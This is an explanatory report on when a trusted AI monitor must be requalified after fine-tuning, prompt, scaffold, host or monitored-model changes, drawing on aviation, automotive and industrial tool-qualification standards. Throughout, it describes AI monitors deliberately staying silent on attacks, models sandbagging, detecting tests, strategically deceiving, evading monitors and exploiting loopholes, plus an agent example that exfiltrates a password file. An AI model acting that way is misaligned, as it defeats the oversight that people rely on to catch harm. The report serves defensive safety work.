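# Requalifying a trusted AI monitor after fine-tuning, a new prompt or new scaffolding

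## What makes an AI monitor trusted

An AI monitor is a model that reads another AI model's actions or written reasoning and scores or flags anything that looks harmful. Companies use monitors because AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) do more work than people have time to check. A monitor is trusted when its users rely on it to report bad behaviour and never to hide it on purpose. Trusted monitors are usually weaker than the models they watch, and that is a large part of why users trust them.

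Suppose a company asks a strong coding agent to speed up a slow database query. The agent rewrites the query and runs the tests, but it also adds a line that copies a password file to an outside address. Before any action runs, the software sends it to an older, cheaper model, along with the original request and an instruction to rate how suspicious the action is from 0 to 100. The rewritten query gets a 3. The line that copies the passwords gets a 92, which is over the company's threshold, so the software holds the action and alerts an engineer. The older model might have rewritten the query badly, but it can still recognise password theft.

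The company can later change several parts of this arrangement. It might fine-tune the monitor, which means training it further and so changing its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. It might rewrite the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, which here includes the instruction to rate suspicion, the user's request and the action. It might let the monitor write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a score. Or it might build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, several steps or helper models, so that the monitor can open the files the agent touched. Elicitation means using methods such as better prompts, tools or a round of fine-tuning to get a model to show the most it can do. A new elicitation method, by contrast, can change what people know about a monitor while the monitor itself stays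 the same.

Any evidence the company has for trusting its monitor came from tests of one combination of these parts. Engineers in aviation and car safety have a similar problem when someone updates a software tool they have already qualified, meaning documented as reliable for a stated use.

### Failing by mistake and failing on purpose

Suppose the line about the passwords gets a 4 and goes through. The monitor may not have been good enough to catch it, perhaps because the agent disguised the line well or the file was too long for a weak model to follow. This is a capability-based failure. Or the monitor may have recognized what the agent was doing and deliberately not flagged it, which is a trust-based failure.

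An attack the monitor fails to recognize and one it knowingly lets through both appear in the company's logs as a harmful action with a low score. Some cases are hard to classify even in principle. If the monitor doesn't raise an alert because of a comment in the agent's code, the comment may have fooled it, or it may have recognized the attack and let it through.

The difference between honest mistakes and deliberate silence matters because ordinary testing deals only with the mistakes. A monitor that makes honest mistakes will make roughly the same ones in a test as in deployment, provided the test resembles deployment, so its developers can count the misses and train it to do better. A monitor that would deliberately stay silent has every reason to do well in the test and stay silent only in a case that matters. Calling a monitor trusted is a claim only about this second, trust-based kind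 of failure, so a trusted monitor can still perform badly.

### Why weak models get the trust

To stay silent deliberately, a model must work out that it is acting as a monitor and that the case is real, not an exercise. It needs a goal that extends beyond its current answer, and a reason to think that the other model's success would serve that goal. It must also judge whether people or other safeguards will notice. It has probably had to do much of this during training and testing without being detected. A model that cannot do these things cannot deliberately stay silent, whatever its inclinations.

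A model's good inclinations are much harder to show than its inability to deceive, because a dishonest monitor that waits for an opportunity would leave the same record of good behaviour as an honest one. Testers can check for inability by instructing the model to be as devious as possible and seeing how far it gets. Developers therefore usually trust weak models and not strong ones.

Three claims can therefore stand behind the use of a monitor:

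- The incapability claim is that the monitor is too weak to deceive its overseers deliberately and get away with it.
- The disposition claim is that tests and training history show no tendency in the monitor to deceive or sabotage.
- The detection claim is that the monitor catches a stated share of bad behaviour at a stated false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake.

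Trusted status is the decision to rely on a monitor not to fail on purpose. It depends on the first two claims, while the monitor's usefulness depends on the third. This arrangement is the report's own, though the first two claims closely resemble ones in the literature. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot scheme, an alignment case that it could but will not, and a control case that it could but other safeguards would stop it from doing harm. The third claim, about detection, is part of the control case for the monitored model.

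To test a model's disposition, evaluators put it in a situation where misbehaving would be easy and watch what it does. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a test in which one of Google's Gemini models reviews a series of code changes, including an upgrade to the model that a company uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers do not share, would have a motive to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The testers also ran versions in which the prompt gave the model a hidden goal, to imitate misalignment.

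In practice, the incapability claim often has to make up for a weak disposition claim. For example, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users but judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at evading oversight or understanding its own situation. Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose model, not a monitor, but the same reasoning applies to monitors. The finding about its disposition would have been much more worrying if the model had been more capable.

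### Testing whether a model is too weak

Google's judgement relied on a suite of sixteen tests from Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover facts about itself and its surroundings and use them towards a goal. Phuong and colleagues set the threshold for stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability, reasoning that code review and security monitoring have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. For situational awareness, the threshold is only a basic level. Since the harm requires both abilities, a developer needs to show only that the model lacks one of them.

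The five stealth tests each combine an official task, a secret task and some form of oversight. In one, the model manages a person's email and must make that person miss a meeting without leaving evidence. In another, it advises someone on a hiring decision while steering them towards the weaker applicant. In the third, it answers customer-support tickets under rules that slow it down, with spot checks for violations. In the last two, it must slip forbidden information into outgoing emails without a checker catching it. The checker in one of these tests makes no mistakes but reads only some of the emails, while the checker in the other reads them all but can make mistakes.

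The eleven situational awareness tests put an agent on a simulated user's computer with a goal and an obstacle it isn't told about. For example, a settings file may cap the agent's output at a length too short for the task. The agent is free to edit the file, and the test measures whether it notices that the file is the problem.

Both halves of the suite measure ability rather than inclination, so the stealth tests openly instruct the model to pursue the secret task. A model passes a stealth test by beating the better half of the human participants, and a situational awareness test by succeeding in more than 20% of attempts. The inability argument holds if the model passes fewer than four of the five stealth tests or fewer than nine of the eleven situational awareness tests. The researchers concede that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

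Phuong and colleagues ran the suite on seven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model passed more than two stealth tests or more than three situational awareness tests. On four of the situational awareness tests, no model succeeded even once. On the email stealth test with the fallible checker, every model succeeded less than a quarter of the time, compared with 56% for humans. On the hiring stealth test, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro got people to pick the wrong applicant without arousing suspicion in 43% of trials, compared with 32% for human researchers who tried the same thing. Phuong and colleagues attributed this more to speed than to cunning, because people under time pressure relied on an assistant that answered quickly.

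Failing these tests is meant to be stronger evidence than passing them. The tests are deliberately easier than real sabotage, so a model that fails them under direct orders almost certainly could not carry out real sabotage, while a model that passes may still be harmless. However, the researchers acknowledge that they took no measures against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. This may not matter much for a very weak model, which would first have to realise that failing was in its interest, but it presumably matters more as models improve. The human baselines are also limited, with only five participants on some tests.

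Another difficulty is that the suite was not designed for monitors. A monitor could deliberately let an attack through by returning one low score at the right moment, without cleaning up a log or persuading anyone. Top human-level stealth may therefore be too high a threshold, since a model well short of it could still betray its users in this way. On the other hand, a monitor that only reads text and returns a score has no settings file to edit and little chance to explore its surroundings. A developer making the incapability claim for a monitor would do better with tests built around the monitor's job.

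### How newer models score

The original results are now out of date. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro still passed only three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google ran. The public version of the stealth suite, in Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, also has four tests. Three months later, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model could solve consistently. The best scores on those three tests in the original study were 1%, 0% and 15%. The stealth results had barely changed, and results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent, so the model stayed below Google's alert threshold.

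By then the company was preparing a formal threshold for these abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April version, defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Below that level, the risk is acceptable because the model is too weak. Above it, the company has to show either that its safeguards reduce the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. In this report's terms, a developer that can no longer make the incapability claim must either base its trust on the disposition claim or rely on safeguards instead of trust.

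In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the line, according to the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The weaker models of 2025 have not become more capable, unless better elicitation shows that they could do more all along. A company can go on using one of them as a monitor, but the models it wants to monitor keep improving, and a monitor that falls too far behind will miss things. The natural remedy is a newer small model, but small models are changing too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers a low-priced model that a company might well choose for monitoring. The model remained below the threshold, with stealth similar to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro and stronger situational awareness. It could also correctly identify when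 it was in a test environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence for the disposition claim when the model can detect the test.

### Trust in a model or in a setting

Some researchers reject the idea of a trusted model. They hold that people trust a model only in a particular setting, where they have tested it enough to predict the behaviour that matters.

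The situational awareness results give this view some support. When Phuong and colleagues told the agents about the relevant settings, success rates rose dramatically. The agents had been able to remove the obstacles all along but hadn't noticed them, so part of their apparent weakness came from the prompt, and a few added sentences fixed it. Still, the weights set some limit on what any prompt or scaffold can bring out, and a model whose limit is far below the dangerous level would be safe to trust in many settings. The practical disagreement is over how much more capability a new prompt or scaffold could bring out of a given monitor.

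Improvements to a monitor tend to use up that room, so the changes most worth making may also weaken the reason for trusting it. Imagine that the monitor from the first example keeps flagging the company's nightly backups, which also copy sensitive files to another machine. An engineer adds a paragraph to its prompt that explains how the company's systems fit together, which transfers are routine, and what happens after an alert. False alarms drop and the detection claim gets stronger. But the new paragraph also gives the monitor much of the knowledge about its own situation that it would need to fail on purpose. Fine-tuning on examples of attacks, access to tools and longer reasoning could all have the same double effect, since some of what makes a model better at catching deception may also make it better at deceiving.

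## How safety standards treat a changed tool

Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and industrial control systems use other software to produce and check it. They generally have to qualify one of these tools before they can rely on its results without checking them by hand. Tools change often, so each industry's safety standards include rules for changes to a qualified tool. An AI monitor most resembles the tools that check software, because it can miss harmful code but doesn't write any.

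### Aviation: the tool and its surroundings

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. In its circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both as a way to show that software meets the safety rules. Manufacturers may choose another way, but those that choose this one must follow it in full.

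DO-178B, an older edition of the standard, divided tools into two groups. As AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* explains, a development tool could insert an error into flight software, while a verification tool could only fail to detect one. The current standard has five levels of tool qualification, and according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, the level depends on both the tool's role and the criticality of the flight software. A verification tool ordinarily needs only the lightest level. It needs the next level up if it checks highly critical software and the developers use its results to justify dropping other checks.

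A tool can need requalification even if nobody has altered it. If a manufacturer wants to claim compliance with the current standard and one of its old verification tools now needs the stricter level, the FAA expects the manufacturer to requalify the tool under DO-330. A company is in a similar position when it stops having engineers read an agent's code because the monitor has done well. The monitor hasn't changed, but the company now relies on it for more.

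Under the circular, a manufacturer needs a tool change impact analysis if it changes the tool or the tool's operational environment, meaning the computer, operating system and other software around it. DO-330 covers a changed environment in section 11.2.2 and a changed tool in section 11.2.3. After the analysis, a manufacturer with an old verification tool at the lightest level can either verify it again by its existing process or requalify it under DO-330.

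When only the environment has changed, the analysis must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. *OS and Platform Independent Tool Qualification in Safety Critical Systems* (Kumar, Eswaran and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers must re-evaluate a tool after every such change, even a new version of the operating system, and requalify it if they can't prove equivalence. This work can cost more than the system they are building.

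It is usually unreasonable to require a changed tool to be completely equivalent to the old one, because the change was meant to alter its behaviour. The FAA leaves the details of analysing a changed tool to DO-330, but its own rule for modified flight software gives a good idea of what is involved. The manufacturer works out how extensive the modifications are, what they affect, and what verification would show that the software still does its job and meets the standard. It then does that verification and summarises the results in its certification documents.

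Fine-tuning a monitor changes the tool, and moving it to different server software changes the environment. A new prompt is harder to classify. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) defines software to include all the data that determine a system's calculations. By that definition, a monitor's weights and its prompt are both part of the tool.

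By the same reasoning, replacing the monitored model changes the monitor's environment. If the company replaces its coding agent with a stronger one, the monitor itself is unchanged, but it has to judge actions unlike the ones in its tests. The company would have to show that the monitor handles the new agent as well as the old one, or requalify the monitor.

### Cars: whether anyone would catch the mistake

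ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, bases the amount of evidence a tool needs on what happens when it goes wrong. *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, sets out the steps. Developers list each use of the tool and the errors it could make in that use, then give each use two ratings.

The tool impact rating is TI1 if the tool can neither put an error into the product nor hide one that is already there, and TI2 otherwise. All tools for testing a product get TI2. The error detection rating is TD1 if the rest of the development process would very probably catch the tool's error, TD2 if there is a medium chance of this, and TD3 if someone would catch it only by coincidence. Together, the two ratings give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

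| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means less confidence in the tool. According to Siemens, TCL1 means high confidence and no further qualification, while TCL3 means low confidence. Siemens also stresses that the level depends on how developers use the tool as well as on the tool itself.

The monitor from the password example could fail in at least three ways. It might give a nightly backup a score of 90, and an engineer would open the alert and see that nothing is wrong. That failure is TD1, so it needs no more than TCL1. The monitor might return a garbled answer without a score. This is also TD1 if the software blocks every action that has no score, but TD3 if it lets them run. Or the monitor might give the password theft a score of 4. The action then runs, and if nobody looks at actions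 below the threshold, the company will learn of the theft only by luck. This failure is TI2 and TD3, which makes it TCL3, so the company has to qualify the monitor for it.

Developers can lower the level by adding a later check. In TÜV SÜD's example, one tool drops from TCL3 to TCL1 because its errors have become easy to detect. For the monitor, having a person read a random 5% of the actions that pass would not be enough, since that would find a single theft only one time in twenty. A second monitor that reads every action might justify TD2 or even TD1, provided it doesn't miss the same attacks. If the company later switches off the second monitor, the first one goes back to TCL3 even though nobody has changed it.

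ISO 26262 gives developers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3: they can point to successful past use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool by testing it, or show that its makers followed a safety standard. The preferred methods depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle system would be. At TCL3, the standard favours past use and supplier evaluation for the two less dangerous grades, and validation and development to a safety standard for the two more dangerous ones.

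An AI company with a monitor at TCL3 would have to depend mostly on validation. According to TÜV SÜD, no safety standard fully applies even to developing ordinary tools, and training a language model is even further from what those standards cover. Validation means showing that the tool meets its stated requirements, analysing its errors and examining how it reacts to abnormal conditions. The tests have to match how the tool is actually used. For a monitor, abnormal conditions might include a file that breaks off halfway or an action so long that the model loses track of it.

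Developers can't hand all of this work over to the supplier. Roberto Bagnara, of the University of Parma and the tool company BUGSENG, argues in his slides *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel.* that a tool can be qualified only in the specific context where people use it, and that final responsibility lies with the user. He calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. TÜV SÜD, which certifies tools, sees more value in certificates, but it too limits them to the certified versions and the uses in the manual.

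### Why past use counts for one version only

A company might argue that its monitor's year of trouble-free use should still count after a small update. ISO 26262 sets conditions for this kind of argument. According to TÜV SÜD, the tool must have the same purpose and uses, a comparable environment and an unchanged specification, and there must be enough data and a systematic record of known errors. TÜV SÜD also notes that frequent changes to tools are a practical weakness of this approach.

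A year's operating record is a sample of one version's behavior, so it helps predict how that version will score similar cases next year. An updated monitor may score some of those cases differently. The company presumably updated the monitor to change its scores on some actions, such as the backups. The old record cannot show whether scores on other actions changed too, because it contains none of the updated monitor's scores.

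IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems in industry, is slightly less strict. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, covers software that has a long history of use and is going into a new safety system. Developers may combine the operating hours of several versions, but only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one. They have good reason to combine them, because even the lowest of the standard's four safety levels needs about three million hours of failure-free running, according to EL-Sayed (2024) in *IEC 61508*.

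The 61508 Association also wants developers to estimate the true rate of faults, since users don't report every fault they meet. This is a serious problem for monitors because a missed attack may leave no sign, whereas somebody usually notices when a compiler produces a broken program. A year without known misses may only mean that nobody looked for them, so past use is weak evidence for a monitor's detection claim even when the monitor hasn't changed.

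### Industry: every new version

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, including what the standard calls off-line support tools. These are tools that help people develop software but cannot directly influence the safety system while it is running. They fall into three classes:

- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the running code.
- T2 tools test or verify. They can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. Examples are static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it.
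- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running code, so they can introduce errors.

A monitor that only scores and flags actions is closest to T2. It would move towards T3 if the company let it rewrite the code it was checking.

The standard requires developers to qualify every new version of an off-line tool. They may reuse evidence from an earlier version if they can document that the differences do not affect how the tool works with the other tools in the set and that the new version is unlikely to contain new faults. The 61508 Association adds that nobody can assume the second condition holds for complex tools such as compilers.

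A language model is at least as hard to predict as a compiler. A company could reasonably reuse its evidence after correcting a spelling mistake in the monitor's log files, because the correction never reaches the model. It could not reasonably do so after fine-tuning the monitor, because it would have no grounds for calling new faults unlikely. When only earlier versions of a T3 tool have a record of successful use, the association expects developers to put more weight on validating the new version, and that seems right for a monitor too.

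One of the association's suggestions for validating a new compiler is to use it to rebuild an old version of an application, run the same tests on both builds and compare the results. This method is easy to adapt to AI monitors. A company could keep a large set of past actions, some of them harmful, run them through the old and new monitors and look at every action whose score changed a lot.

The association is equally strict about settings. Many compilers can optimise a program to run faster, and users choose how aggressively. Developers must treat any change to that choice as a significant modification of the safety software, even though the compiler itself is the same, because optimisers sometimes remove code that appears to do nothing but may be a deliberate safety check. Monitors have similar settings, such as the limit on how much reasoning the model may write before it gives a score.

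### What the third edition changes

EL-Sayed, an engineer at the testing company UL Solutions, criticises the current edition of IEC 61508-3 for not requiring more evidence for T2 and T3 tools as the system's safety level rises, and for not requiring developers to analyse the risks of tool errors.

The third edition deals with tools in a new Annex H, which is binding in the draft that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote. EL-Sayed described the annex's method in November 2024, before that draft came out, so some details may have changed. The approach is similar to the one for cars. Developers decide whether a tool can introduce errors or only miss them, how much its errors matter for safety on a scale from 1 to 4, and how easily its users would detect them. Together, these three judgments determine the required level of confidence, also from 1 to 4.

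In a use with the highest safety impact, a monitor that can only miss errors needs level 3 if nobody would detect its misses, level 2 if people would detect them in data derived from its output, and level 1 if they would see them directly in its input or output. A tool that can introduce errors would need level 4, 3 or 1 in the same three situations. So for the most critical uses, the required level depends more on whether someone would catch the tool's errors than on whether the tool can introduce them.

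Annex H also gives past use a limited role. EL-Sayed's table of evidence lists a history of use as highly recommended at level 2 but only recommended at levels 3 and 4. It lists control over the tool's configuration and an assessment of the tool where people use it as highly recommended from level 2 upwards.

The third edition is not out yet. IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed the standard as in development after voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition and its rule about new versions remain in force. The new edition probably won't contain much about AI either, because the 2025 draft only refers readers to outside guidance.

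### Where a monitor is unlike a compiler

A compiler handles qualification tests and ordinary work in the same way because it cannot distinguish them. Some AI models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, can, so validation mainly shows how often they make unintentional mistakes.

Tool standards were not designed for deliberate failure. IEC's new edition has no binding requirements on malevolent action arising from security risks, except in the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to security standards instead. This exclusion presumably concerns human attackers, but a monitor that deliberately stayed silent would be more like an attacker than like a faulty compiler.

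It is reasonable to apply tool standards to a monitor only if the incapability claim holds. If the monitor is too weak to deceive anyone, all its failures are unintentional, and a company can test it much as it would test a static analyser. If a change casts doubt on that claim, good validation results are no longer enough to requalify the monitor. A change impact analysis should therefore start with the incapability claim, before anyone measures detection rates.

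Nuclear regulators offer some help with the disposition claim. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven regulators and technical organisations, considers it widely accepted that assessors cannot judge safety software by testing the finished code alone. It also wants evidence of how the software was developed and whether its developers were competent, and it states that its positions apply to machine learning. For a monitor, that evidence is largely its training history. Fine-tuning adds to that history, so the company has to examine the new training data before it can make the disposition claim again.

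Small changes are also harder to contain in a model. Change impact analysis works for ordinary software because engineers can trace which parts depend on the one they changed. The 61508 Association tells assessors to look for modular designs for this reason. If safety functions share software with other functions, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are independent.

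Nobody can reliably show such independence inside a model's weights. If the company fine-tunes its monitor only to stop false alarms about backups, under the association's rule it would also have to retest whether the monitor catches password theft, disguised attacks and everything else in the detection claim. But much of the scaffold is ordinary code, so engineers can often show that a change to the part that sends out alerts doesn't affect what the model reads or how it scores.

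The biggest mismatch may be in when the monitor runs. A monitor that reviews finished code before release, or yesterday's logs, is fairly close to an off-line tool. The monitor in the password example reads each action before it runs and can stop it, so it directly influences the running system and falls outside IEC 61508's definition of an off-line tool. When part of a support tool becomes part of the running system, the 61508 Association requires developers to treat that part as a safety element in its own right. The tool rules are therefore only a minimum for a live monitor.

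The closest equivalent to an AI monitor in these standards is a diagnostic function, software that watches the rest of a system for faults. IEC has added requirements for these functions to the third edition of Part 2. The 61508 Association's existing guidance already covers two points that matter when a monitor changes. The first is speed, because a diagnostic function has to detect a fault before it can cause harm. A monitor that reasons for longer may score actions more accurately but still be worse if the software stops waiting for the score and lets the action run.

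A change can also make a monitor less independent of the system it monitors. For example, a company might replace its monitor with a newer small model trained partly on the outputs of the coding agent it will watch. The new monitor's average scores could be better even though it is more likely to share the agent's blind spots. A test on attacks written by people might not reveal this.

Most of the rules on when to re-examine a tool therefore still make sense for monitors, including those on settings, environments and greater reliance. The rules on reusing old evidence need more care. Running stored actions through the old and new versions can show that the detection rate hasn't fallen on those actions, but not that the new version should still be trusted. A monitor that has become able and willing to let one particular attack through could still score the same as the old version on every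 stored action.

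## Recording the approved configuration and tracing what a change affects

A company can work out what a change affects only if it knows exactly what it tested. A change impact analysis like the FAA's therefore has to start from a configuration record, a list of everything the company held fixed when it qualified the monitor.

### What to write down

The list begins with the weights. The record should include a hash as well as the version name, because a supplier can release new weights under an old name. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

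Several entries describe how a computer runs the weights. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. The serving software loads the model, passes requests to it and combines the prompt and the action into one text. Sampling settings control how that software picks each new token from the probabilities the model calculates. The best-known setting is temperature, and when it is zero the software always picks the most likely token.

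The company should record the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request, word for word, because one missing instruction can apparently matter more than the choice of model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a check that a 20-line program can do as well as possible. On average the models fell 39 points short. The shortfall had no detectable link to how capable each model was, although nine models are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. More than half of the shortfall disappeared once the researchers told the models what to compare.

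The record should also include the monitored model's name and tasks, and how much of its work the monitor sees. It should list the elicitation methods testers used, because the claim that a monitor is too weak depends on how hard they tried to elicit stronger capabilities.

The company should also keep the raw test scores from several runs of each action, since an unchanged monitor can score the same action differently each time. Simon Willison, a blogger, reported in 2025 that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab had traced this mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch made every run match, with an overhead of about 34%. If an unchanged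 monitor scores a nightly backup anywhere from 74 to 83, a new score of 82 doesn't indicate that the monitor has changed.

### Linking each item to the claims

The incapability claim rests on ability tests, the disposition claim on behaviour tests and training history, and the detection claim on scores for actions that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. In the table below, "keep" means the old evidence still applies. "Check" means someone must determine whether the change could matter, usually by briefly comparing the old and new versions, and record the reason. "Renew" means the company needs new evidence. The entries are judgements about how each part affects a model, not rules from a standard.

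| Item that changes | What to record | Incapability claim | Disposition claim | Detection claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version, file hash | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Tokenizer | Version, file hash | Check | Check | Renew |
| Numerical precision | Bits for weights and for calculations | Check | Check | Renew |
| Serving software | Version, hardware, message template | Check | Check | Check |
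| System prompt | Full text | Check | Check | Renew |
| Output format | Permitted answers, handling of bad ones | Keep | Keep | Renew |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and other limits on token choice | Keep | Check | Renew |
| Reasoning budget | Maximum tokens before the score | Renew | Check | Renew |
| Tools | Each tool and its permissions | Renew | Renew | Renew |
| Memory | What the monitor keeps between cases | Renew | Renew | Renew |
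| Alarm threshold | Score that triggers an alert | Keep | Keep | Renew, from saved scores |
| Monitored model | Version, reasoning effort, what the monitor sees | Check | Check | Renew |
| Monitored model's tasks | Types of work, access to systems | Keep | Check | Renew |
| Elicitation methods used in testing | Prompts, tools, training, number of attempts | Renew | Check | Keep |

To use the table, the company finds the row for the changed item and reads across. Suppose it lowers the alarm threshold from 80 to 70. This doesn't change the monitor's abilities or inclinations, so the claims about them still hold. The company doesn't have to run the monitor again, because it can use the saved scores to count how many labelled actions reach 70.

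When a better elicitation method becomes available, the detection claim stands, but the incapability claim needs new evidence. The disposition claim also needs review, because a monitor more capable than testers thought might have recognised the behaviour tests as tests.

Sampling settings get a "check" for disposition because a response that never appears at temperature zero may occasionally appear at a higher temperature. When several items change at once, the strictest entry in each column applies. Several "check" entries together may also justify new tests, because the changes can interact.

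### When a stronger model replaces the monitored one

If the company replaces its coding agent with a stronger one, the monitor's catch rate may not hold even if the monitor is unchanged, because the rate was measured with the old agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and treats it as depending on both models. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that explains itself faithfully in French to a monitor that doesn't understand French.

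There is good reason to expect the rate to fall. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to catch models that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors did better, although the step from 14 to 72 billion helped little. Stronger monitored models were harder to catch, which the paper attributes to their better reasoning making the cheating harder to spot.

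*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess. It estimates that overseers 400 points weaker than the system they watch succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate, but 10.0% of the time at finding a backdoor in code. The success rates fall further for stronger systems. The estimates come from fitted curves, so the ordering of the tasks is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

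Recent tests of real models support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in one of the institute's simulations, 45% of the escape attempts a new model carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

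But a newer model isn't always harder to monitor. OpenAI found in 2025 that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that two large reinforcement learning runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. A company that switches to a new agent therefore has to measure how well its monitor works on that agent. It needs samples of the new agent's ordinary work to measure the false alarm rate, and harmful actions by the new agent to measure the catch rate, for example from runs in which testers instruct it to misbehave. Stored actions from the old agent can't replace either set.

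The choice of metric matters because the new agent may misbehave more or less often in the tests than the old one. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and passes 98% of harmless ones. If 10% of the actions in the test set are harmful, its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alerts that are correct, is about 0.87. If only 1% are harmful, F1 drops to about 0.46, even though the monitor still catches and passes the same percentages.

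Guan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate:

0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88

The result doesn't depend on how common harmful actions are, and random guessing scores 0.25. However, it doesn't show which kind of error has increased. A monitor with the two rates reversed would also score 0.88 but would flag 10% of harmless actions instead of 2%, so a company should report both rates as well.

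The switch may also change what the monitor can read. Guan and colleagues compared monitors that saw only the agent's actions, only its chain of thought, or everything. Monitors that saw everything generally did best, and those that saw only actions did much worse than those that saw only the chain of thought. If the new agent's supplier hides its chain of thought, the company loses that evidence. Turning down the agent's reasoning effort to save money can have a similar but milder effect.

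Published results can help the company choose an agent before it runs its own tests. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards of several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. In those tests, Guan and colleagues normally used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor. A small trusted monitor may be unable to follow an agent that scored well with this stronger one.

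The incapability claim can usually stand, because the monitor's weights, prompt and tools are the same and the ability tests never involved the coding agent. The "check" in the table covers what the new agent writes, since that text becomes part of the monitor's input and might reveal more about the monitor's situation. The disposition claim needs a check mainly when the monitor and the new agent are related, because a monitor might treat an agent from its own model family differently from an unrelated one.

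If detection is worse after the change, an obvious remedy is to let the monitor think for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this helps a weak monitor watching a strong agent, especially if the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought. But raising the reasoning budget is a separate change with its own row in the table, and it means the incapability claim has to be checked again, even though the first change didn't affect that claim.

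### When the host changes the precision or the software

Many companies run their monitor through an outside host, which may change the numerical precision, the serving software or the hardware without telling them.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how this can go wrong even when the host never meant to change the model. In early August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Also in August, a misconfiguration made some servers produce out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

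Another fault came from numerical precision. The models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but a compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits. The steps then gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model of the kind a company might well use as a monitor.

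Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A monitor that returns a single number can't. If the software drops the most likely token, the start of "92", the monitor will output something else, and the score may fall below the threshold.

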